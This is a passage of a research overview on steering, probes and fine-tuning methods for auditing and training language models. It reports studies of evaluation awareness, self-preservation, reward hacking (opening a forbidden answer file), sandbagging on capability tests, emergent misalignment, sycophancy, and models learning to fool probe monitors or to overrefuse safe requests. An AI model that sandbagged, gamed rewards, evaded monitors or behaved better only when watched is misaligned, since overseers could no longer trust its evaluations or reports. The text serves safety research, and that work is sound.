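| MMLU | 99.7 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9 | 0.5 | 97.9 | 79.1 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 37.9 |
| SG-Bench jailbreaks | 19.8 | 0.4 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| WildChat (real users) | 14.8 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 |

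On all 14 test sets in the full comparison, the vector removed more signs than the sentence about deployment, so a comparison using only that sentence would have favored steering. But the sentence saying that this was not an evaluation matched or beat the vector on 13 of the 14. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the deployment sentence did little because a model can be in deployment and under evaluation at the same time.

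The prompt's better result has limited relevance, because nothing in training gave this model a reason to doubt what it was told, and evaluators most need another method for models that do doubt such assurances. Users also seldom say that they aren't running a test, so the sentence itself might arouse suspicion. The section sign measures only whether the model recognizes a test, not whether it behaves worse when it doesn't. Donnelly and colleagues describe an earlier model organism, by Hua and colleagues, that writes type hints in its Python code only when it thinks it is being tested. Steering it towards deployment reduced the type hints, so in that case steering changed a trained habit as well as the recognition.

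The vector was useless for detecting recognition. When used to predict the sign just before the model started reasoning, it had a median score of 0.485 across four test sets, where 0.5 is guessing. The best trained probe scored 0.661, and the best tool of any kind scored 0.717. The probes in AxBench had the opposite weakness, detecting well but barely steering.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports the same mismatch in six other open models, using the same 16 pairs. At the best layer, the direction separated test prompts from real conversations fairly well. But its value on a prompt hardly correlated with whether the model mentioned testing, and for most models it did no better than a random direction. Steering towards "test" raised the models' stated recognition of being tested by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering the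 other way had no consistent effect, because these models rarely mentioned testing even without steering.

If suppressing a model's recognition of tests doesn't change its behaviour, recognition may not matter, or the model may not have recognised the test in the first place. Steering in both directions helps to distinguish these cases. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing test recognition in Nemotron 49B left its self-preservation rate nearly unchanged. Steering towards recognition cut the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, while the share of answers with words about testing rose from 0.8% to 5.2%. This suggests that the model would behave better if it suspected a test, but seldom suspected one without steering.

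### Steering a concept to test for bias

Evaluators have a similar difficulty testing for bias. They can change "male" to "female" in a loan application, but a model may also infer gender from other details, too many to list. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) instead change the model's internal representation of the concept. They remove explicit mentions of gender or race from the prompt and compute a vector for the concept from other texts. They then move each activation to a neutral point along that vector and steer from there at eleven strengths, from one end of the concept to the other. They fit a line to the outputs across these strengths and use its slope as the model's sensitivity to the concept. A slope near zero means that the concept doesn't affect the decision.

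They applied this in January 2026 to four simulated decisions: convicting a defendant based on a short statement, rating a loan applicant's credit risk, admitting a student and answering a medical exam question. The black-box comparison changed the defendant's dialect, the loan applicant's stated gender, the student's first name, or the patient's ethnicity or stated gender. Both methods found little bias in most models on admissions and medicine, which is reassuring because a method that found bias everywhere would not be useful. Steering often found more bias than the black-box method on loans and trials.

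To test whether the extra bias was real, Cyberey and colleagues used the same loan applications but replaced the applicant's gender with a first name. The table shows the gender gap in bad-credit predictions, in percentage points. A negative number means the model predicted bad credit less often for women.

| Model | Steering | Stated gender | Names used almost only for one sex | Names at least 90% one sex |
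|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 | −1.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 | −1.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.03 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | −3.66 | +1.10 | −1.84 | −0.44 |

Stating the applicant's gender did not reveal a bias in Llama or the finance model Fin-Llama3, but steering did, and so did using the most strongly gendered names. This agreement is good evidence that steering had found a real tendency. It also shows that a better black-box test could find the bias, though the steering result prompted Cyberey and colleagues to look for one. Steering seems to show an extreme case, since Llama's gap is only about a quarter of the steered figure when the test includes every name that is at least 90% one sex. Names are an imperfect check because they also hint at age and ethnicity. Adding them changed the share of output variation explained by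 other details, such as credit history, by up to 7 percentage points, compared with at most 1 point for steering.

The trial results are less convincing. Steering towards the vector's "Black" end raised conviction rates in all four models, by about 2 to 20 points. Stating the speaker's race in the prompt also had a large effect, but in the opposite direction, with all four models convicting Black speakers 6 to 15 points less often than white ones. Changing the speaker's dialect, a subtler cue, raised conviction rates only in the legal model Saul 7B, by 2.9 points compared with 19.7 for steering. When the same model was steered with a second race vector, built from other texts and applied at a different layer, its measured sensitivity was 4.6. In the other three models, neither change to the input reproduced the rise seen with steering.

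### Whether the model could ever reach the steered state

One possible explanation for the trial results is that steering put the models into a state that no transcript of a defendant would produce. The same objection applies to suppressing test recognition. Suppose a model's activations measure 8 along the "test" direction during evaluations and 3 during ordinary use. Subtracting 12 gives −4, a value that ordinary use never produces, and the model's behavior there may be irrelevant to deployment. Subtracting 5 gives the ordinary value of 3, but everything else in the activations still comes from an artificial scenario, so the model may be in a mixed state that occurs neither in tests nor in ordinary use.

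An artificial intervention with proper controls can provide evidence about whether test recognition is one of the causes of good behaviour, much as disabling a gene can show what the gene does. Such an intervention can't show how often a model will misbehave in use, so the 8–9% for Sonnet 4.5 is not an estimate of how often it would delete incriminating files at a real company.

Researchers can check whether a steered state is realistic by looking for the same relationship between activations and behaviour without steering. Anthropic sampled ten responses from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 to each of its 100 staged temptations. Among the responses that didn't mention testing, four of the SAE features predicted good behaviour slightly better than chance. So the relationship exists without steering, but those features explain little of why the model behaves well in one run and badly in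 another. A stronger check is to find an ordinary input that reproduces the steered behaviour, as the names did for Llama's credit ratings.

If no such input is found, misbehaviour under steering may be a false alarm. Good behaviour in an unreachable state is equally weak evidence of how the model behaves in the states it does reach. Anthropic accepts that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would not be enough, and still wants to see the model act in fully realistic scenarios. Bad results are more serious for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can add the same vector and put the model in a state that no prompt can produce.

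## Controlling what a model learns from fine-tuning

Besides steering a model while it runs, researchers can use its activations during fine-tuning to influence what it learns from the training data. This matters most when every example teaches both a wanted and an unwanted lesson, as with the X-rays from two hospitals, and better data are unavailable. Filtering can't solve this because it would remove every example. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) notes that deleting examples of the unwanted behaviour also deletes what they teach about the wanted one.

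### Male professors and female nurses

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built such a case from short professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses, using a training set in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier mostly learned to tell men from women. On a balanced test set, its answers matched the person's gender in 87.4% of cases and their profession in only 61.9%.

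Their method, SHIFT, removes the unwanted lesson in four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's answers on the training set, and keep the ones that contribute most. This gave 67 features.
2. Have a person read the texts that activate each feature and the tokens it makes more likely, and decide whether it has anything to do with the task. Marks and colleagues rejected 55 of the 67, including features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
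3. Set the rejected features to zero.
4. If accuracy has suffered, train the classifier a little more on the same biased biographies.

The first step asks how the classifier's loss $m$ on an input $x$ would change if a feature's activation $a$ were zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so the method estimates the change from gradients:

$$m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x) \approx -a\,\overline{\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}}$$

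The bar is an average over ten points between zero and the feature's actual value. The table gives results on the balanced test set, in percent. The last column is the accuracy on the worst-performing of the four groups, one of which is male nurses.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
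| 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on data that included male nurses and female professors, although SHIFT used no such examples. This result depends on interpretability in the strict sense, because the second step would have failed if the features' descriptions had been scrambled. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. They counted any single entry of an activation vector as a neuron, so this doesn't contradict the later findings about neurons inside MLPs.

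The comparison leaves out a simpler method, in which a developer could strip the names and pronouns that indicate gender from the biographies before training. SHIFT is more useful when nobody knows in advance what the misleading cue is, provided that the person reading the features recognises it. A language model can do some of this reading. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used one to filter the features of Gemma 2 2B, and removing the features it selected also improved a biased classifier.

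Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried a related approach on chest X-rays in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, the Goodfire paper behind Booth's press report. In the training images, every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, so a classifier could rely on the drain instead of the lung. An AI agent picked out the features of a medical-image model that didn't look like evidence of disease, including drains, ECG leads and text at the image border. Training then penalised the classifier for relying on the corresponding directions. Several versions of the penalty raised accuracy in the worst group from 33.3% to at least 56.0%, the accuracy reached with balanced training data.

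Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's result by 4 percentage points. The directions also came from 600 X-rays that included drains without collapsed lungs and collapsed lungs without drains. The agent therefore had images that separated the two cues, although it had no labels for the drains. SHIFT worked without such images.

### Removing a concept while the model trains

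Casademunt and colleagues extended this idea from classifiers to language models in 2025 with concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). The first step is to find directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept. Take these as the columns of a matrix $V$, at right angles to each other and of length 1. During fine-tuning, replace each activation $\mathbf{h}$ at the chosen layers with

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - VV^{\top}\mathbf{h}$$

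This is the removal formula for steering, applied to several directions at once. The same projection applies to the gradients as they pass back through the layer, so training gets no signal along those directions either. After training, the projection is removed and the model runs normally. The hope is that a model that can't use the concept during training will learn to fit the data some other way.

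CAFT first succeeded on multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue. Casademunt and colleagues then tried it on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. In the standard example, described in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models that learned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The aim of the CAFT test was for models to learn to write insecure code without becoming generally misaligned. Marks, who worked on CAFT, reports that the models did learn to write insecure code and were up to ten times less misaligned than after ordinary training. The tenfold figure is a best case, and later comparisons were less favourable.

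One possible weakness is that a model can learn to represent the same concept in other directions. Fel and colleagues show how in a simple linear model. A matrix $W$ encodes the input, a projection $P$ removes the concept's directions, and a vector $\mathbf{w}$ turns what remains into a prediction with error $\delta$. If $x_u$ is the unwanted feature, the column of $W$ that reads it changes during training according to

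$$\dot{W}_u = -(P\mathbf{w})\,\mathbb{E}(\delta\,x_u)$$

Just after the projection starts, the model makes errors that $x_u$ could correct, so the average on the right isn't zero. Training therefore begins to encode $x_u$ in directions that $P$ doesn't remove and that already affect the output. This slows once the model has learned to predict well without the feature.

Fel and colleagues saw this in an image model that had to identify birds without relying on the background. When they penalised one fixed background direction, the model began to encode the background along another. Recomputing the direction every 50 training steps raised accuracy in the worst group from about 85% to 95%. Someone who uses CAFT with fixed directions should therefore check whether the concept has moved to a different direction.

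### Training with the unwanted trait switched on

The opposite approach, called preventative steering, is to supply the unwanted trait from outside during fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2025, using persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as evil or sycophancy. The developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can extract a persona vector from a description of the trait in ordinary language.

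It seems odd that pushing a model towards evil should make it less evil. A toy calculation shows why it can. Suppose the training examples call for a trait level of 1, of which the weights supply $u$ and the vector supplies $\alpha$. Training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u + \alpha - 1)^2$$

and so $u$ settles at $1 - \alpha$. Without steering, the weights learn the whole trait. With $\alpha = 1$ they learn none of it, because the vector already accounts for what the examples show. With $\alpha = 1.5$ they end up at −0.5, so the model has less of the trait than it started with once the vector is gone.

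Inoculation prompting also controls what a model learns, by adding a sentence to the training prompt that describes the unwanted trait. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they told the model during training that it always speaks Spanish, it later answered in English without that prompt, but still often in capitals. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. A control prompt that mentioned writing code but not the flaws in it did not.

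This method needs no access to activations, and Tan and colleagues ran it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, cites this simplicity as the method's advantage over steering. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) groups both methods under "explaining away", the idea that training puts less pressure on the weights to encode a trait if the prompt or the vector already accounts for it.

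### Which defence works best against emergent misalignment

In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting and three other defences. They trained models on harmful code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates given answers, steering prevented emergent misalignment very well and kept the text coherent. But models also learned the narrow task less well, and steering could stop a model from learning anything in reinforcement learning, where it learns from its own attempts. A model pushed towards evil may rarely make a good attempt to learn from.

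Inoculation prompting worked well on a 32-billion-parameter model and less well on a 7-billion-parameter one. It also weakened the narrow lesson, whereas Tan and colleagues found that their models still learned it. The best method overall was simply to mix in examples of good behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues scored each candidate example $d$ by

$$s_d = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

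Here $L$ is the average loss per token, which is low when a model assigns the answer a high probability. The term $\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}$ averages this loss over several deliberately misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. High-scoring examples are therefore answers that an aligned model would give but a misaligned one wouldn't. The researchers removed refusals, which had made the models' answers less coherent, and then mixed the highest-scoring examples into the training data.

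This method uses token probabilities but no activations. It succeeds partly because emergent misalignment is a less constrained problem than the one with professors and nurses. Ordinary examples of good conduct are plentiful, so nobody has to find training examples that separate insecure code from general malice.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, in which both the wanted and the unwanted lesson extend beyond the training task. In one setup, the training data contained dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French, and the model had to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Across nine setups and five model families, inoculation prompting and preventative steering had the best trade-offs among the existing methods, and CAFT did worse on average. However, the confidence intervals were wide. In the four setups with emergent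 misalignment, the prompting and steering results were also each the best of three variants, while the paper reports no such selection for CAFT.

Inoculation prompting works only if a prompt can already bring out the trait. In three setups where no prompt could, for example because the model refused to write hate speech, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods. CAFT did slightly better, and preventative steering did well in two of the three. Inoculation prompting may also hide the trait rather than remove it. Riché and colleagues found that prompts that contradict the inoculation prompt or share its keywords can bring the trait back. *Conditional misalignment* similarly reports models that behave well on standard questions but badly when a question contains cues from training.

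Riché and colleagues' method had the best average trade-offs. They train a small set of extra weights to show only the unwanted trait, attach these weights while the model learns the task, and then discard them. The basic version did well in all three setups where prompts failed and left fewer hidden triggers than inoculation prompting. The method requires access to the model's weights but no interpretability work.

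### Probe signals as part of the reward

In reinforcement learning, the developer can subtract a probe's score from the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire used probes as a reward to reduce made-up facts. Fel and colleagues later ran the cheating experiment that Booth describes. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target, and a forbidden file contained the exact number.

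For each problem the model made 32 attempts. Fel and colleagues measured how strongly each attempt's activations at layer 19 pointed in a "cheating" direction and took the highest value, $M_i$. They then changed the reward $r_i$ to

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda\,\frac{M_i - \bar{M}}{\sigma_M}$$

where $\bar{M}$ and $\sigma_M$ are the mean and standard deviation over the 32 attempts. The strength $\lambda$ was at most 0.4, and it shrank when the rewards themselves hardly varied. A correct answer earned between 0.8 and 1, so an attempt that looked much more like cheating than the others could lose a large part of its reward.

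With ordinary training, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to every attempt within ten updates. Penalising a random direction made no difference. With the probe penalty, cheating nearly disappeared and the model solved 96 to 98% of the problems honestly. That success rate is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because the target was always the lowest number in the range, a pattern the model could learn.

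Results on chess puzzles, which played no part in training, are more convincing:

| Model | Opens the forbidden file | Solves the puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary training on the number game | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the model's own activations | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty from a separate, frozen model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

The behavioural baseline discarded every attempt that opened the file. It worked in only one of three runs, perhaps because discarding an attempt gives the model no reason to avoid repeating it, while a penalty does. A fairer baseline would also subtract points, but based on the text instead of a probe. Opening a file with a known name is easy to detect, and *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* found in a similar case that a nearly perfect probe added almost nothing to a quick check of the output.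 Fel and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a text-based penalty, so it doesn't show that a probe was necessary.

One advantage of the probe is that it can transfer between tasks, unlike a rule that looks for one file name. Some of the directions came from invented examples of cheating on general software tasks, and they still worked on the number game. It is unknown whether any of this works at the scale of leading models, since Booth puts the tested models at roughly 1/300th of that size.

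### How a model can learn to satisfy the probe

A model can lower a probe's score by behaving better or by changing how it represents the same behaviour. Which one happens depends partly on whether gradients flow back through the probe during training. If they do, training can directly change the probe's input activations. If the score is used only as a reward, training changes which texts the model tends to write.

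In the number game, both versions stopped the cheating, but when gradients flowed through the probe, its accuracy at recognising forbidden file access fell from 98% to 57% (guessing would give 50%). In the versions where gradients did not flow through it, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. A newly trained linear probe reached 97% to 98% in every case, so the information was still there in a different form. However, retraining a probe requires new labelled examples, and a developer who kept relying on the old one would see little sign that anything was wrong.

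Fel and colleagues went further and used an internal score as the entire reward for training models to avoid harmful answers. The table shows results for Mistral 7B. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1, and the last column shows how well the original probe ranks harmful answers above safe ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Training | Harmfulness | Unfamiliar safe requests answered | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
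| None | 0.70 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Preference training on graded answers | 0.25 | 91% | 0.86 |
| Gradients through a probe | 0.16 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Reward from a frozen copy's activations | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |

Using the frozen probe as a reward removed nearly all harmful answers but made the model refuse about a third of safe requests. Preference training, the behavioural alternative, left more harmful answers but kept the model as willing to help as before. After longer training with the frozen probe, the probe still worked, but the model had learned to get low harmfulness scores by writing useless text, either long moralising passages or repeated refusals. After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, the original probe scored 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than safe ones. Each setting had only one training run.

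### A lesson that no single example shows

Fel and colleagues outperformed behavioural methods most clearly on sycophancy. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. DPO made the open model OLMo 3 7B more likely to abandon its answer when a user objected. Yet a language model labelled fewer than 1% of the answers in the training data as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected answers than preferred ones.

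The likely cause is that most preferred answers came from a large Qwen model and most rejected ones from a small Qwen model. The large model is over ten times as sycophantic, so OLMo may have learned this difference even though few individual answers show it. That would help explain why removing the 30,000 pairs that most strongly activated a sycophancy probe reduced sycophancy only slightly.

Fel and colleagues instead penalised OLMo for using sycophancy to tell the answers apart. Let $s(\mathbf{z})$ be the margin by which the model favours the preferred answer, as a function of its activation $\mathbf{z}$, and let $\mathbf{v}$ be the sycophancy direction. They added a multiple of

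$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big((\nabla s(\mathbf{z})\cdot\mathbf{v})\,(\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{v})\big)^2\right]$$

to the training loss. The first factor measures how much the margin responds to the direction, and the second how much of the direction is present. The product estimates how much sycophancy contributes to the preference.

This penalty kept sycophancy near its level before DPO and preserved nearly all of the model's gains on six benchmarks. It also worked on OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preventative steering did fairly well too. Filtering, inoculation prompting and a penalty on individual answers were no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by making the model learn less of everything.

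Several other versions of the penalty failed, so success depended on the exact formula. Fel and colleagues also did not compare the penalty with mixing in training examples in which the model politely keeps a correct answer, which Marks's rule of thumb would suggest trying first. They could measure sycophancy by asking a factual question and then objecting to the answer, and a developer can use the same procedure to write such examples. A few thousand of them might have worked as well as the penalty.

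## Bringing out capabilities that a model withholds

Evaluators also use fine-tuning to find out what a model can already do. Developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing it for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems. If the model can do more than it shows in the test, they may release it with too few safeguards.

A model can perform below its ability for innocent reasons. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, mention language models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. But a developer might also hide a capability from auditors, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. Or a model might sandbag, which means performing below its true ability on an evaluation. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, write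 that developers could cause sandbagging by accident, for instance with unlearning that suppresses dangerous knowledge without removing it.

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical prompts for the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would bring out those answers without supplying the skill itself. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can translate French words may ask it to act as a professional translator but may not paste a dictionary into the prompt.

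### Locking a capability behind a password

Few natural cases of hidden capabilities are known, so Greenblatt and colleagues made their own. They fine-tuned a strong model on good answers to prompts that contained a password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts that didn't. In the coding task, for example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to write code as badly as a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password.

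The experimenters know the password, so they can measure what such a password-locked model is really able to do. They then try to reach the same level without it. If $a$ stands for accuracy, the share of the hidden performance that a method recovers is

$$R = \frac{a_{\text{elicited}} - a_{\text{locked}}}{a_{\text{password}} - a_{\text{locked}}}$$

A model that scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation has $R = 30/40 = 0.75$. A value above 1 means the method raised the model's score above its score with the password.

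Fine-tuning on correct answers worked very well. For code, maths and explaining bugs, one demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance if the model trained on it many times. Using 512 demonstrations was not much better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full written solution contains more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

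The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, wrote them, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but did not reach their own best performance, however many examples they got. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance when the experimenters had only poor answers to start from but could recognise good ones, unless the starting answers were too poor.

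Demonstrations for one kind of problem also restored performance on other kinds, even those with a different password. This would help evaluators, who could train a model on easy problems and then measure its ability on hard ones.

### A blind test with five models

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models were locked, but a real evaluator doesn't know whether a model is withholding a capability. In December 2025 Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, reported an auditing game that posed this harder problem. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning puzzles, programming, difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond), tic-tac-toe and hacking challenges.

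The red team trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model and gave some models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident overall that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each benign model was, and a referee had to find its evidence clear enough.

| Model | What it was | Credence after phase 1 | Credence after phase 2 |
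|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with quirks | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, with quirks | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. (The credences are probably more extreme than the team's real beliefs, because of the rule for winning.)

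In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models or use gradients. It relied mainly on reading transcripts and prompting the models. Cedar's mistakes looked like a weak model's, and the team concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Yew looked suspicious because the team expected a model of its apparent size to do better, but it was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts took Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as a possible sign that the model was aiming for an average result.

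The prompts included worked examples and 16 system prompts, some of which, such as Bible verses, should not have helped a benign model. Yet these did help some benign models, often more than they helped Cedar. The only useful result was an 8-percentage-point gain for Oak on the hacking challenges, which led the team to flag Oak correctly. The variety of prompts also made it hard to run each one often enough to tell a real gain from chance.

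The blue team also trained deception probes on each model's activations, recorded while the model played an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave high scores on Cedar across many of the tests and were more informative than anything in Cedar's transcripts. But they also gave high scores for the quirks in Baobab and Oak. Maple looked deceptive too, because the team had compared it with too few ordinary conversations. The probes on Oak failed a basic check because their scores did not rise when the team told the model to underperform.

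The team therefore gave the probes little weight. In hindsight, its answers would have been somewhat better if it had trusted them, but an evaluator who sees probes flag several models, and can explain only some of those cases, has good reason to be cautious.

Black-box methods had done better in an earlier trial game with simpler models. In that game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other and made no false accusations. The sandbagger it caught was trained on answers from a model instructed to underperform, and some of its mistakes were obviously deliberate.

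### Restoring performance without proving sandbagging

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and was allowed to fine-tune. For each test it trained on, it took one transcript of a Claude model solving a problem, trained the model it was investigating on that transcript many times, and kept the version that improved most. Cedar improved so much on so many tests that the team became confident, correctly, that it was sandbagging. Maple improved little, which lowered the team's suspicion just enough for it to conclude, correctly, that Maple was not sandbagging.

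The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the hacking challenges, so it judged that Oak was not sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues did this training after the game, a single demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Training on one demonstration therefore restored full performance in both sandbagging models, though only the Cedar result was obtained blind.

The password raises Oak's score on the hacking challenges by only 13 points, so $R$ is about 2.7. Most of the 35 points can't have come from undoing the lock. The demonstration must also have taught Oak something, or brought out ability that the original model didn't normally show.

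Benign models can improve for the same reasons. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 points, and the team continued to believe that the model was sandbagging. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always plays the same way, so a model can win every game by copying the moves in the demonstration. Most models' scores rose to nearly 100%. Keeping the best version after many rounds of training also makes every gain look slightly larger than it is.

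Evaluators often don't need to know why the score rose to decide on safeguards. If one example is enough to make a model good at hacking, developers should plan for a model that is good at hacking. But the reason matters to anyone who wants to know whether the developer or the model is deceiving them. It also matters because a model that withholds its ability on one test may do so on others that nobody has thought to train on.

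Oak also did not show the transfer between tasks that Greenblatt and colleagues found. Training Cedar on one science transcript raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points, but training Oak on tasks other than hacking barely improved its hacking. Oak sandbagged only on hacking, so demonstrations of other tasks had no sandbagging to correct. An evaluator who worries about selective sandbagging needs a correct demonstration for each task of interest.

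In earlier work, anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, had brought out withheld capabilities in some models, but it improved none of these. Taylor and colleagues note that the earlier training data were often much more similar to the tests.

Taylor and colleagues also looked at SAE features after the game. Features for hedging, programming errors and refusals were more prominent in Cedar and Oak than in the original Llama model the red team had built them from. However, the most active feature in the original model during the tests was also about refusing, even though that model refused nothing. The researchers remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped the blue team. A blinded evaluator would not have had the original model for comparison.

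### Adding noise to a model

Fuzzing means adding random noise to a model's weights or activations and checking whether it performs better. Noise should normally make a model worse, but if the habit of underperforming is more fragile than the underlying ability, moderate noise may disrupt the habit first. Fuzzing is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to write a correct demonstration or know where in the model the habit is.

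Taylor and colleagues tried this on the weights of Cedar and Oak after the game. They measured the improvement ratio

$$\xi = \frac{\max_{\sigma} A(\sigma)}{A(0)}$$

where $A(\sigma)$ is the accuracy with noise of strength $\sigma$. On tasks where the models were sandbagging, $\xi$ averaged 1.094, compared with 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. For a model with a score of 40%, these ratios would mean rises to 43.8% and 41.5%. The difference was statistically significant but not consistent from task to task, and the models often improved even after the password had unlocked them. Some of that improvement is to be expected, because the ratio uses the best of several noise levels.

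The same researchers had seen ratios of about 2 in models that were merely told to underperform. Noise may therefore disrupt instruction-following much more easily than it disrupts a habit trained into the weights. Adding noise to the activations seems to have similar effects. It can make a model told to answer like a toddler do better at arithmetic, but it didn't improve a password-locked maths model when the model always chose its most likely next token. When that model sampled its answers more freely, even the best of 100 random vectors improved it only slightly.

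### Changing selected attention heads

Noise changes a model blindly. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, instead try to locate the parts that behave differently during sandbagging. Their paper concerns attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer. The method compares two conditions, one in which the model answers honestly and one in which it sandbags:

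1. Run the model on the same 400 questions in both conditions, and record the output of every head at the last token of the prompt.
2. Measure how closely the outputs of each pair of heads vary together across the questions, and link the top 25% of pairs in each condition.
3. Sort the heads into groups that vary together in the honest condition.
4. Find the heads that lose the most links within their own group when the model sandbags.
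5. Set the outputs of those heads to zero at the last token of the prompt.

For the second step, they compute a set of correlations $\rho_r$ between two heads and combine them as

$$S = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{r}\log\left(1-\rho_r^2\right)$$

This gives extra weight to strong relationships. A single correlation of 0.6 contributes 0.22, while one of 0.9 contributes 0.83.

When a prompt told models to underperform, links within groups became rarer in all four models, with each of the four ways of forming the groups. Switching off the selected heads raised Mistral-24B's MMLU score from 24% to 53%, while switching off the same number of random heads gave 22%. Across the four models, accuracy under an honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 points. The choice of heads therefore matters, although it uses only a formula and doesn't require anyone to understand what any head represents.

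A trained version starts with the selected heads switched off and learns a small correction from correct demonstrations. It replaces a head's output $\mathbf{z}$ with

$$\mathbf{z}' = g\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{u}\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z})$$

where $g$ and $\mathbf{u}$ begin at zero and the rest of the model stays fixed. With four demonstrations, this brought Mistral-24B to 71.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.1% for full fine-tuning. On Qwen3-32B the scores were 70.3% and 63.6%, but putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 73.0% without any training. With 16 demonstrations, full fine-tuning on Qwen reached 73.8%, against 71.5% for the heads.

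The trained version's clearest advantage is reliability. With four demonstrations on Qwen, the standard deviation between runs was 1.3 points, compared with 19.3 for full fine-tuning. One unlucky fine-tuning run could lead an evaluator to conclude that the model lacks the capability, though the evaluator can guard against this by repeating the run a few times and keeping the best result.

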